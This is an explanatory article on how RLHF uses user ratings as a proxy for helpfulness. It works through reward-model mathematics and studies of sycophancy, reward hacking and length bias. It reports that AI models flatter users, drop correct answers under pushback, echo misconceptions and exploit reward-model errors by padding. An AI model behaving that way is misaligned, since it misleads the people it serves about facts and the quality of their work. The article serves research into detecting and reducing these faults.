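# User satisfaction as a stand-in for helpfulness in RLHF, and the biases it puts into reward models

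## How ratings come to stand in for helpfulness

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude. People rate a model's answers, a reward model learns to predict those ratings, and training pushes the chat model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers adopted the method because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but almost anyone can say which of two answers they prefer. People mostly prefer answers that help them. Where their preferences consistently differ from their interests in the same direction, training teaches the chat model to agree too readily, flatter, pad its answers, sound surer than it should or give overly optimistic advice.

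Suppose a pharmacist applying for a hospital job pastes the advertisement, her CV and her cover letter into a chat window and asks whether the letter is ready to send. A cheerful answer would call it warm and professional, swap one verb and wish her luck. A more useful answer would tell her to wait, because the advertisement asks for experience in preparing sterile drugs and the letter never mentions the two years of it on her CV. But it is late and she wants to be done, so she gives the cheerful answer the thumbs-up.

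Many applicants would be grateful for the criticism, and some would find the praise empty. But she rates the answer within seconds of reading it, when she can judge it by little more than how it sounds and how it makes her feel. Nobody asks her for a rating three weeks later, when the hospital replies.

Helpfulness is how well an answer serves the user's real aims and interests, including effects she sees only later. Satisfaction is how pleased she is with the answer when asked to judge it. A rating is the recorded sign of that satisfaction, whether a thumbs-up, an emoji, a score or a choice between two answers.

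### What developers say they are aiming at

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave. The January 2026 text distinguishes helpfulness from "naive instruction-following or pleasing the user". It lists five things Claude should attend to, and illustrates most of them with a user who wants a bug fixed. Her immediate desire is the fix, and Claude should interpret that request neither too literally nor too liberally. Her final goal is a working program, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices. She also has background standards that she wouldn't think to mention, such as staying in the same programming language. Claude should respect her autonomy, which includes her right to have the bug fixed her way even after Claude has voiced doubts. It should also give weight to her wellbeing, including her long-term flourishing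 as well as her immediate interests.

A user can tell right away whether she got the fix she asked for, but not whether the program will still work next month or whether relying on Claude is keeping her from learning a skill she wanted. Askell and colleagues recognize this gap. They want Claude to avoid sycophancy (agreeing with, flattering or validating a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment), and they accept only the kinds of reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". They also warn against the opposite fault, in which the model decides for itself what the user "really" wants. Even so, they write that people should leave their conversations "feeling better off", which describes satisfaction. It is hard to describe helpfulness at length without referring to how people feel about it.

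OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec, its public description of intended behaviour. The October 2025 edition (OpenAI, 2025) includes a section on sycophancy. OpenAI writes that the assistant exists "to help the user, not flatter them", that the facts in an answer should not change with the phrasing of the question, and that someone who asks for criticism should get a "firm sounding board". In one example, about a haiku on a late-night McRib, OpenAI marks as a violation a reply that praises the poem's vividness without mentioning that it lacks the traditional 5-7-5 syllables. The rule is a default that users can explicitly override.

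OpenAI has revised its Model Spec several times since. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update in August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganised the whole text around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and honesty. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the new passage that bears most directly on ratings. In it, OpenAI warns that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people in cases they did not fully anticipate. The model should consider how a user might respond if they had missing information or more time to think, since people sometimes regret sending angry emails. It may raise the point with the user, but it should not treat its forecast of what they would eventually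 decide as a decision they have made.

The two companies thus describe nearly the same target, which is what people would endorse after reflecting for themselves. Both also concede that their models do not always meet it. Part of the difficulty is that training needs an immediate score for each of a very large number of answers. Nobody has a way to measure what people would endorse on reflection, but ratings are cheap to collect and available immediately.

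### From ratings to a trained model

A chat model begins as a base model, which has learned from a large body of text to predict what comes next. Given a question, it may continue with more questions. Developers therefore start with supervised fine-tuning, in which they train the base model to imitate good answers that people or existing models have written for a broad set of prompts. The result is a serviceable assistant, which researchers call a policy because they treat it as a probability distribution over the possible answers to a prompt.

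Developers then collect ratings. The policy writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a paid annotator picks the best one under the developer's guidelines. Users can also supply ratings, but they rate answers to their own questions, and only when they choose to.

From these choices developers fit a reward model. It is usually a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it reads a prompt with an answer and gives out a single score. Anthropic's papers call it a preference model. To connect scores with choices, developers generally assume the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, then

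P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The function on the right is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any gap in scores into a probability. Equal scores give 50%. A gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Inverting the function gives the gap from the win rate. If a share w of annotators prefers an answer, its score is higher than the other answer's by ln(w / (1 − w)), so a 73% win rate means a gap of ln(0.73 / 0.27), or about 1.

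Fitting means adjusting the reward model until it gives the recorded choices the highest probability it can. For each pair, the training program computes a loss of −ln P(winner beats loser). If the reward model scores A one point above B and the annotator chose A, the loss is 0.31. If the annotator chose B, the loss is 1.31, and the program adjusts the scores much more. The loss depends only on the gap between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so the scores have no natural zero. It also doesn't depend on why the annotator chose an answer. An answer that 73% of annotators prefer gets a one-point lead whether they prefer it because it is correct or because it compliments them.

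In the last step the policy answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm shifts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Unchecked, this process tends to drift into strange text. The reward model has learned from answers that resemble those of the starting policy, and far away from them its scores are guesswork. So developers add a KL penalty, short for Kullback-Leibler, the measure of distance between two probability distributions. For an answer y to a prompt x, the policy earns

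r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)),

where π is the policy in training, π₀ the model it started from, and β the price of moving away. If the policy has become twenty times as likely to give some answer as it was at the start, that answer costs it 3β.

The optimal policy under this trade-off multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often, and their scores are one point apart, so that 73% of annotators prefer the higher-scoring one. At β = 1, the trained policy gives that answer 73% of the time, matching the annotators' split. At β = 0.5 it does so 88% of the time, and at β = 0.1 more than 99.9% of the time, so it almost never gives the answer that 27% of annotators preferred. The penalty limits how far the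 policy moves from the starting model, regardless of whether the higher scores come from flattery or accuracy.

Thumbs need slightly different treatment, because a thumb belongs to a single answer and there is no rival to compare it with. Here developers fit a model to predict the probability of a thumbs-up itself:

P(thumbs-up | x, y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(x, y))).

This is ordinary logistic regression with a neural network supplying the score s. An answer that would please 90% of raters scores 2.2, and one that would please 80% scores 1.4. Meta has fitted a model of this kind to users' "love" reactions. A score of zero now means even odds of pleasing a rater, but the scores also reflect factors unrelated to the quality of the answer. For example, people asking about holiday recipes probably give more thumbs-up than people disputing a tax bill. This topic bonus cancels out when the policy is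 only choosing among answers to one prompt. It cancels less completely in a long conversation, because the policy's earlier replies influence what the user brings up next. Developers also have to decide whether to treat an unrated answer as uninformative or as mild disapproval.

### Four substitutions

Four substitutions connect the pharmacist's interests to the finished model's behaviour, and each can fail in a different way. Satisfaction stands in for benefit, a recorded rating stands in for satisfaction, and a predicted rating stands in for the recorded one. Finally, the behaviour that training produces stands in for the answers that would really have earned high ratings.

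User satisfaction is a good measure of benefit when the user can check the result, as with a script that either runs or crashes. It is a poor measure when the effects come late, or when the user asked because she doesn't know the subject and so can't spot a mistake. Ratings of feedback on a user's own work are also less reliable, because praise is pleasant whether or not she has earned it. Sometimes a preference is hard to interpret. OpenAI says that in January 2026 it shortened the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on a question at two of its settings, having observed that users prefer faster responses. A quick answer may well be worth more to most of them, but their preference doesn't show whether the quick answers are right as often.

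Recording satisfaction loses more information. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down reduces a user's reaction to a page of text to one bit, so a user who liked the tone but distrusted the figures can't report both. Annotators rate everything they are given, but they judge answers to other people's questions and don't live with the consequences. Users do, but most of them don't rate, and those who do are not a random sample. For example, suppose a plain answer pleases 700 of 1,000 users and a flattering one pleases only 600. If 2% of users rate the plain answer, whether or not it pleased them, it gets 14 thumbs-up and 6 thumbs-down, an approval rate of 70%. If the users pleased by the flattering answer rate at 4% because they are in a good mood, and the others still rate at 2%, it gets 24 thumbs-up and 8 thumbs-down. Its approval rate is then 75%, higher than the plain answer's even though it pleased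 fewer users.

The reward model predicts ratings for answers that nobody has rated, and it can use any feature of the text that correlated with high ratings in its training data. If thorough answers were rated highly and thorough answers tend to be long, then length predicts high ratings. The reward model may then give longer answers higher scores even when the extra length adds nothing. Its training data may contain too few short, complete answers to correct this error.

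Optimisation then selects for such mistakes. Its simplest form is best-of-N, which draws N answers from the policy and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Suppose each score is the sum of an answer's real value and an independent error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. The best-scoring of 16 answers will on average score 2.5 above the mean, measured in standard deviations of real value. Half of that lead is real and half is error, because picking the top score selects for overrated answers along with good ones. Raising N strengthens both effects. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy raises its measured reward through features that do not serve the intended target. This can happen without any intention on the model's part if the scores have a flaw and there is enough search to find it.

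### Noise, bias and more data

Whether rating errors are harmless or serious depends on whether they consistently favor one kind of answer. If annotators hit the wrong button one time in ten, regardless of which answer is better, a true preference of 73% shows up as 68%, and the gap in scores shrinks from 1 to about 0.8. The better answer still scores higher, and more comparisons make that ranking more certain. Annotators' personal tastes do little more damage as long as they balance out, because one annotator's fondness for bullet points offsets another's dislike of them.

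If two answers are equally useful but one flatters the reader, 60% of annotators might choose the flattering one. With 100 comparisons, the developer can estimate that share to within about ten percentage points, and with 10,000, to within about one. But the estimate approaches 60%, when the share that would reflect helpfulness is 50%. This is systematic bias, an error in the same direction across many examples, and more data of the same kind only makes the reward model more confident of the wrong value. To remove the bias, developers need information that the ratings lack, such as an expert's check of the facts or a report from the user after she has seen how things turned out.

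In an early study of the method, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler and colleagues used 60,000 human comparisons to train a version of GPT-2 to summarise articles. The model learned largely to copy whole sentences from the source. Annotators liked the results, but the team suspected the annotators were relying on simple rules of thumb. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used about 40 contractors to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. That year at Anthropic, Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to pick the more helpful of two replies in live conversations. They mostly let the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" meant, including how it differed from satisfaction.

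In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured what happens when a policy is optimised too far against a reward model. Real annotators would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model to label pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, then optimised policies against the smaller models using either best-of-N or reinforcement learning. The small models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose for a while, levelled off and then fell. The large model's score followed a curve of the form d(a − bd) under best-of-N and d(a − b ln d) under reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy, and a and b are constants fitted to the runs. Bigger reward models and more labels delayed the decline. A KL penalty did not improve the large model's score at any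 given distance, and worked much like stopping early.

That experiment isolates the step from recorded ratings to predicted ones. It used the large model's scores as the ground truth, but that model was itself trained on human ratings. If it had shared the annotators' bias toward flattery, a policy that learned to flatter would have looked like a success on both measures. The curves therefore show how a policy exploits the reward model's errors in copying the large model, but don't measure the large model's own errors.

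### What has changed in training

Developers now use several training signals rather than one reward model fitted to one set of comparisons. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on separately weighted reward signals, which cover whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the Model Spec, and whether users like them. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the result without a rater. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic also has Claude criticise and revise its own answers against written principles during training, so human ratings are no longer the only guide. Those ratings now come from ordinary users as well as annotators. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* confirmed that the company uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals from ChatGPT to shape its models.

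User satisfaction is now one of the signals added together to produce the reward, and its weight can determine whether flattery is rewarded. Suppose flattery raises an answer's score by 0.5 points on a signal for what users like and lowers it by 0.8 on a signal for accuracy and candour. With equal weights, flattery reduces the total reward by 0.3. If the weight on what users like is doubled, flattery increases the total by 0.2, even though no rater has changed their mind and neither signal has become less accurate. OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped weaken the signal that had been holding sycophancy in check.

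## Agreement with the user: how a slight preference in the ratings grows in training

When a user guesses at an answer or states an opinion, the model can agree with it. People tend to like being agreed with whether or not they are right, so their ratings may be systematically biased toward agreement. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) made the first close study of this question in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They worked with Anthropic, so they could examine the reward model behind Claude 2 as well as Claude 2 itself.

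They first confirmed that five assistants of the time, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, behaved this way. When a user suggested a wrong answer and added "but I'm really not sure", accuracy fell by as much as 27%. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", GPT-4 changed its answer on 32% of questions and Claude 1.3 on 86%. The assistants also adjusted their feedback on a text to match the user's opinion of it. Claude 2 called a paragraph about the colour of the sun "a strong scientific argument" when the user liked it, but said the same paragraph rested on "a flawed premise" when the user disliked it.

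### What raters and reward models chose

To find out whether ratings encourage this, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from the helpfulness data that Bai and colleagues had collected from crowdworkers. They used GPT-4 to compare each pair of answers on 23 features, including truthfulness, friendliness and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then fitted a logistic regression, which scores an answer by a weighted sum of those features. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices in data not used to fit it. A preference model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, was right about 72% of the time, so the 23 features captured nearly everything that a large model could predict.

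Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer raters chose, though in some versions of the analysis an authoritative tone predicted their choices better. Truthfulness also helped an answer win. The preference for agreement was modest, since no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, other things being equal. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rise from 50% to 56% corresponds to a 0.24-point increase in score.

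The team built a set of 266 misconceptions to test what happens when truth and agreement conflict, which a regression on old data can't show. They sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty by the probability Claude 2 gave that each one was true. The easiest level includes the belief that sound can travel through a vacuum, and the hardest includes the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. For each misconception, they compared a sycophantic answer, which agreed with the user and argued the case well, with two truthful ones. One only corrected the user, and the other also explained the mistake.

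Claude 2's reward model scored the sycophantic answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer scored higher 45% of the time. To make the tests difficult, the team drew 4,096 sycophantic answers to each prompt and kept the one that an earlier Anthropic reward model scored highest. People wrote the bare corrections, so much of the 95% probably reflects the sycophantic answers' polish and detail. The 45% is more informative because both answers in that comparison give reasons.

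The team also asked crowdworkers to compare the sycophantic answers with the explained corrections. Five people rated each pair, without internet access. They tended to prefer the corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The misconceptions weren't their own, so the sycophantic answers weren't flattering them, and more ratings of this kind would not correct the error.

Optimising against Claude 2's reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues drew up to 32 answers from an earlier Claude model and kept the one the reward model scored highest, the chosen answers deferred less to users' wrong guesses and repeated fewer of their mistakes. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to fit its feedback to their taste. In another test, the team instructed a model to be sycophantic, then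 used the reward model to pick the best of 4,096 answers on the hardest misconceptions. About 75% of the chosen answers were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% when an ideal judge that always favoured truth made the choice. The team did not determine why the same reward model sometimes reduced sycophancy and sometimes increased it.

### When training amplifies agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived the condition that decides the direction. They consider prompts in which the user holds a false belief, and sort the possible answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it. In their notation, the optimal policy under a KL penalty, which the previous section described, is

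π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) e^(βr(x, y)) / Z,

where π₀ is again the starting model and Z is the average of e^(βr) over its answers to the prompt. In this paper a larger β means stronger optimisation. It is the reciprocal of the β in the previous section, so 0.2 there corresponds to 5 here.

Now take any behaviour g that an answer may show, with g = 1 if it agrees and g = 0 if it corrects. Under the trained policy the average of g is E[g e^(βr)] / Z, where E is an average over the starting model's answers. Subtracting the starting rate, E[g], leaves

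change in g = (E[g e^(βr)] − E[g] E[e^(βr)]) / Z = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z.

Since Z is positive, the covariance alone determines the sign of the change. Training increases a behaviour exactly when that behaviour is positively correlated with the exponentiated reward among the starting model's answers. This applies to padding and false confidence as well as agreement.

For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the formula becomes

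change in agreement = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where p is the share of the starting model's answers that agree, m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among agreeing answers and m₀ is the same average among correcting ones.

Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 60% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, its score is then higher by ln(0.6 / 0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.405. For simplicity, let every correcting answer score 0 and every agreeing answer score 0.405. Then m₀ is 1 and m₁ is 1.5^β, so training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5^β. If the starting model agrees half the time, then at β = 1 the value of Z is 1.25, and agreement rises by 0.25 × 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.1, from 50% to 60%. As in the earlier 73% example, the trained model matches the raters' split at β = 1, and stronger optimisation raises agreement well above that level.

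| β | Odds of agreement multiplied by | Agreement after training, from 50% | Agreement after training, from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 2.25 | 69% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 88% | 7.1% |

The last column shows the effect of the factor p(1 − p). If a model almost never endorses a given false belief, training has very few agreeing answers to reinforce. The danger is greatest on questions where the starting model agrees in some samples and disagrees in others, and those are often questions on which users need a reliable answer.

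When optimisation is weak, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so agreement rises if agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones. Shapira and colleagues call the difference between those averages the mean reward gap. In the example, the gap is 0.405, and at β = 0.1 it raises agreement from 50% to 51%.

Under strong optimisation, average scores can mislead because the exponential gives so much weight to the highest scores. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 90% of corrections score 0 and the other 10%, which are unusually good, score 3. Corrections average only 0.3, so weak optimisation favours agreement, which rises from 50% to 55% at β = 0.5. At β = 2, the best corrections get enough weight to reduce agreement to 15%. In the same way, a few outstanding agreeing answers can raise agreement. This may partly explain Sharma and colleagues' mixed results, since they applied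 the same reward model with different methods and starting models.

Best-of-N follows a similar rule, except that only the ranking of answers matters and the size of the gap between their scores has no effect. The change in a behaviour is N times its covariance with U^(N−1), where U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the answer in question. In the example, every agreeing answer outranks every correction, so a correction is selected only if all N answers are corrections. Starting from 50% agreement, best-of-2 gives 75% and best-of-4 gives 94%. These figures would be the same even if raters had preferred agreement by 50.1% to 49.9%.

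### From the raters to the score gap

The score gap comes from raters' choices in mixed pairs, where one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects her. When both answers agree with her, or both correct her, the choice between them can't favour agreement over correction. Shapira and colleagues therefore measure rater bias as an average over mixed pairs only. If a share w of raters picks the agreeing answer, the pair contributes ln(w / (1 − w)), the log-odds of that choice.

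This average equals the mean reward gap if the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters exactly and the reward model has unlimited data and flexibility. The log-odds in each pair then equal the difference between the two scores, and averaging those differences gives the difference between the two groups' average scores. Weak optimisation will therefore raise agreement on that prompt if the average is positive and lower it if the average is negative.

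Raters can choose agreement more than half the time without training increasing it, because log-odds also reflect how lopsided each choice is. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are mild and beat corrections 60% of the time, which gives each a score of 0.405. The remaining tenth are grotesque, perhaps congratulating the user on stopping her medication, and win only 1% of the time, for a score of −4.6. Raters choose agreement in 54% of mixed pairs overall, but the average score of agreeing answers is 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.6, or about −0.09. This is lower than the average for corrections, so very weak optimisation would reduce agreement slightly.

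But if a developer optimises harder with the same numbers, agreement starts to rise once β passes about 0.1 and reaches 57% at β = 1. The grotesque answers can lower an average a lot, but their exponential weight can't fall below zero. Training soon makes them very rare and then reinforces the mild agreement that remains.

Real raters' preferences may also not fit any set of scores. For example, raters may prefer one answer to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which the raters' average log-odds favour agreement by 0.32, but the best-fitting scores favour correction by 0.07. They also limit how much such a mismatch can reduce the bias. If the reward model's average error in predicting mixed-pair choices is ε, and all the true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, the score gap is at least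 the raters' average log-odds minus ε / (δ(1 − δ)). With probabilities between 10% and 90% and an average error of two percentage points, the amount subtracted is 0.22, so a rater bias of 0.405 would still leave a gap of at least 0.18.

This bias favours whatever the user believes, so a developer can't remove it by balancing the opinions in the prompts. If half the prompts come from people who support a policy and half from people who oppose it, raters may reward agreement with both groups. The reward model then learns to score agreement highly, even though its data favour neither side.

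### A penalty that restores the starting rate

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the worked example, an agreeing answer then leads by 0.405 − λ instead of 0.405, and training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(β(0.405 − λ)). If agreement starts at 50%, it stays there only when λ = 0.405, which cancels the lead that the raters' preference added and makes the multiplier 1.

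The general case works the same way. The penalty multiplies the weight of every agreeing answer by e^(−βλ), so agreement returns to its starting rate when e^(−βλ) m₁ = m₀. Solving for λ gives

λ = (1/β) ln(m₁ / m₀),

or zero if m₁ is already no larger than m₀. When agreeing answers differ among themselves, the right penalty depends on how hard the developer optimises. With the mild and grotesque answers above, it is 0.30 at β = 1 and 0.38 at β = 5. Among all policies that agree no more often than the starting model, the one this penalty produces is the closest in KL distance to what ordinary training would have produced. It leaves the relative probabilities of any two correcting answers unchanged, and likewise those of any two agreeing answers.

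The penalty prevents training from adding sycophancy but doesn't remove what the starting model already had. If that model endorses a false belief half the time, so does the corrected one. Finding a separate value of λ for each prompt would take a lot of computation, and the values might not carry over to new prompts, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single value for all prompts on which the user is wrong. This keeps the average rate of agreement from rising, although the rate could still rise on particular prompts.

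To apply the penalty, a developer has to detect when the user is wrong and when the answer agrees, and both are hard. Users often imply a belief by how they frame a question, and an answer can endorse it by leaving it unchallenged. If the detector makes mistakes, the policy can learn to exploit them, for instance by agreeing in words that the detector misses. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty. They point to earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a larger sycophancy penalty made ratings of a text depend less on whether the user said they liked it. Neither result shows how much of RLHF's benefit the minimal penalty would preserve.

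### Tests on public reward models

To measure how often the theory's conditions for amplification hold, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from Sharma and colleagues' test set and added pressure from the user. In some prompts, the user offers a wrong guess, such as that muscle turns into fat without exercise. In others, the user challenges an answer the assistant has already given. For each prompt, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers by instructing the same model either to support the user's position or to put accuracy first. They then scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human comparisons.

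On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, answers that agreed with the user's mistake scored higher on average than answers that corrected it. The share was slightly larger when the user challenged an earlier answer than when she suggested one. It was similar across three reward models ranging from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, so greater size alone did not help within that range. On the remaining prompts the corrections scored higher, so the reward models had no general preference for agreement.

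The team then tested whether the sign of the gap predicted the effect of optimisation. They applied best-of-N sampling to a different model, which had been through supervised fine-tuning but not RLHF. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the rest. A version of the same model after reinforcement learning was more sycophantic overall than the fine-tuned version. The best-of-N result is the stronger evidence because sycophancy rose and fell as predicted, and the answers used to measure the gap came from other models. The comparison with reinforcement learning covers only one pair of models.

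The 30 to 40% figure is less certain than the direction of the effect. An instruction to support the user changes an answer's tone as well as its content, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or warmth, so some of the measured gap may reflect a preference for encouraging prose. The prompts also vary in quality. One asks for the assistant's favourite colour and suggests blue, which is not a misconception the assistant needs to correct. The three reward models are also small, while deployed systems often use much larger private ones. The next section gives agreement rates for five more recent reward models.

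### How much agreement comes before preference training

Sharma and colleagues noticed that Claude 2 was already somewhat sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) followed up on that observation in three families of open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training. They measured how often each copy abandoned a correct answer under pressure, echoed the user's opinions, and validated people who described personal dilemmas.

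By the end of supervised fine-tuning, every model had reached at least 92% of the score it would have on each measure after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average, and left it unchanged or lowered it in the other five. Yang and colleagues conclude that preferences play a secondary role, and that developers should look first at the text they choose for the earlier stages.

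Their results are evidence against the common view that models learn sycophancy mainly from ratings, but they are compatible with Shapira and colleagues' account. Training on a reward that favours agreement on some prompts and correction on others should raise sycophancy in some tests and lower it in others. Some scores were also already near the maximum. SmolLM3 echoed users' opinions 92% of the time before preference training began, so the 0.405 gap in the worked example would add less than three percentage points at β = 1. Yang and colleagues also found some evidence of rater bias in the preference data. They located a direction in each model's internal activity that separates agreeing answers from disagreeing ones, and in all three model families, preferred answers lay further along it than rejected ones.

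The main difficulty in interpreting their study is that leading chat models, which had themselves been through preference training, wrote a sizeable portion of the fine-tuning data. Ratings may therefore have shaped the open models indirectly, through the examples they imitated. Yang and colleagues could not rule this out because the companies don't publish their training recipes. The three open models are also small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

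Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, suggest that studies disagree about the origin of sycophancy partly because they measure two different things. They tested 13 models from five lineages on multiple-choice questions and measured the probability each model gave each option. When the prompt contained a claim such as "I think the answer is B", every base model gave B a higher probability, and the increase was larger if the claim came from a professor than if it came from an unreliable source. That habit comes from pretraining, but giving way in conversation has a different origin. When the user objected to an answer without offering a reason or an alternative, base models largely kept their answer, while every model with later training abandoned it more often than its base model did.

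Yang and colleagues, by contrast, found that base models gave way readily under pressure. But their simulated users made increasingly elaborate arguments, and another model judged the replies, so the two tests are not directly comparable. Yao and colleagues' result also doesn't isolate ratings as the cause, because some of the models that gave way more often had received only supervised fine-tuning. Together, the two studies make it unlikely that ratings are the only source of sycophancy. Ratings could still strengthen it, especially on questions where the earlier stages of training haven't settled a model's answer.

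### Who does the rating

A rater who doesn't share a user's belief may still choose the agreeing answer because it seems kinder or saves the user embarrassment. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest that stressful working conditions may also lead annotators to favour immediate validation. This is still a hypothesis, with a plan for testing it. They have no direct evidence from people who rate chat answers, and the documented strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling. To show how a small shift could matter, they calculate that if stress moved 20% of the choices by 15 percentage points, an even split would become 53 to 47, a score gap of 0.12.

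Raters may also choose the answer they believe, so users who rate answers to their own questions will tend to prefer answers that share their misconceptions. Suppose people who hold some false belief choose the agreeing answer 80% of the time, and everyone else chooses it 40% of the time. If users do the rating, the raters on questions that contain the belief all hold it, and the score gap is ln 4, or 1.39. If independent annotators do the rating and 30% of them hold the belief, they choose the agreeing answer 52% of the time and the gap is only 0.08.

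Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that RLHF produces more sycophantic reward models and policies when people rate answers to their own prompts than when independent raters do. They did not test this, and Sharma and colleagues' two sets of ratings can't show whether it is true. The older comparisons came from crowdworkers' own conversations and the misconception ratings came from independent crowdworkers, but the results aren't comparable because the first set was used to estimate the weight of one feature among 23, while the second recorded choices between two prepared answers. The April 2025 ChatGPT update, which added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward, was not a controlled comparison either. A direct test would have the people who asked the questions and independent raters choose between the same pairs of answers, then train a separate reward model on each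 group's choices. The conjecture matters more as developers draw on users' ratings of their own conversations.

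## Length, confidence and style: what current reward models still favour

Reward models also respond to the form of an answer, and researchers noticed length first. Some preference for length is reasonable because longer answers are often more informative, but a policy can lengthen an answer far more easily than it can improve one. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain from RLHF came from length alone.

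Researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters on three collections of preferences. In WebGPT, human annotators chose between long answers to general questions. In Stack, the preferred answer to a technical question was the one with more upvotes on Stack Exchange. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, and the one it wrote under an instruction to be unhelpful was labelled worse without human judgement. Reinforcement learning lengthened the models' answers in all three settings. On WebGPT, they grew from 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 230.

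To isolate the effect of length, the team grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared rewards before and after training within each group. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length, so about 2% of the gain came from something other than length. That figure is rough because few answers from before and after training were similar in length, and it was 15% in a second run with a stronger KL penalty.

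The team then discarded the reward model and rewarded length directly. Their formula was

R = 1 − |length / L − 1|,

where L is a target, set at 156 tokens for WebGPT. An answer of 156 tokens earns 1, and an answer of 100 tokens earns 0.64 whatever its content. The last two columns of the table give the share of comparisons in which each trained policy beat the fine-tuned model it started from.

| Preferences | Average tokens before and after RLHF | Share of reward gain not due to length | Wins with the learned reward | Wins with the length-only reward |
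|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100, 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203, 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59, 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

OpenAI models imitating human annotators judged these comparisons. Such judges have a length bias, but length alone does not explain their choices. When Singhal and colleagues drew eight answers from the starting WebGPT model and kept the longest, these averaged 141 tokens and won only 48% of the time. The policy trained for length won 56% with an average of 118 tokens. Without a KL penalty, its win rate fell to 53%. The researchers guess that the penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy had to lengthen its answers with description instead. A crude reward can therefore produce a real improvement, which makes it hard to tell from win rates what a reward model has learned.

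A slight preference for longer answers in the training data can dominate a reward model that learns little else from that data. The longer answer was preferred in only 56% of WebGPT pairs, 60% of Stack pairs and 63% of RLCD pairs. Yet when the WebGPT reward model scored eight answers to the same prompt, its scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with their length. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues followed individual pairs through training. On most pairs, the reward model never became confident either way. The longer answer was preferred in most of the pairs it learned easily, and when it was confidently wrong, it had usually picked the longer answer.

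None of the remedies tested worked in all three settings. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward stopped training from making progress on WebGPT and Stack. Balancing the data, so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, removed the correlation between length and reward on WebGPT but left the reward model right only 53% of the time. On RLCD, balancing barely changed the correlation. It worked best on Stack, where the policy wrote shorter answers than the starting model, and those answers beat the ones from ordinary RLHF 57% of the time.

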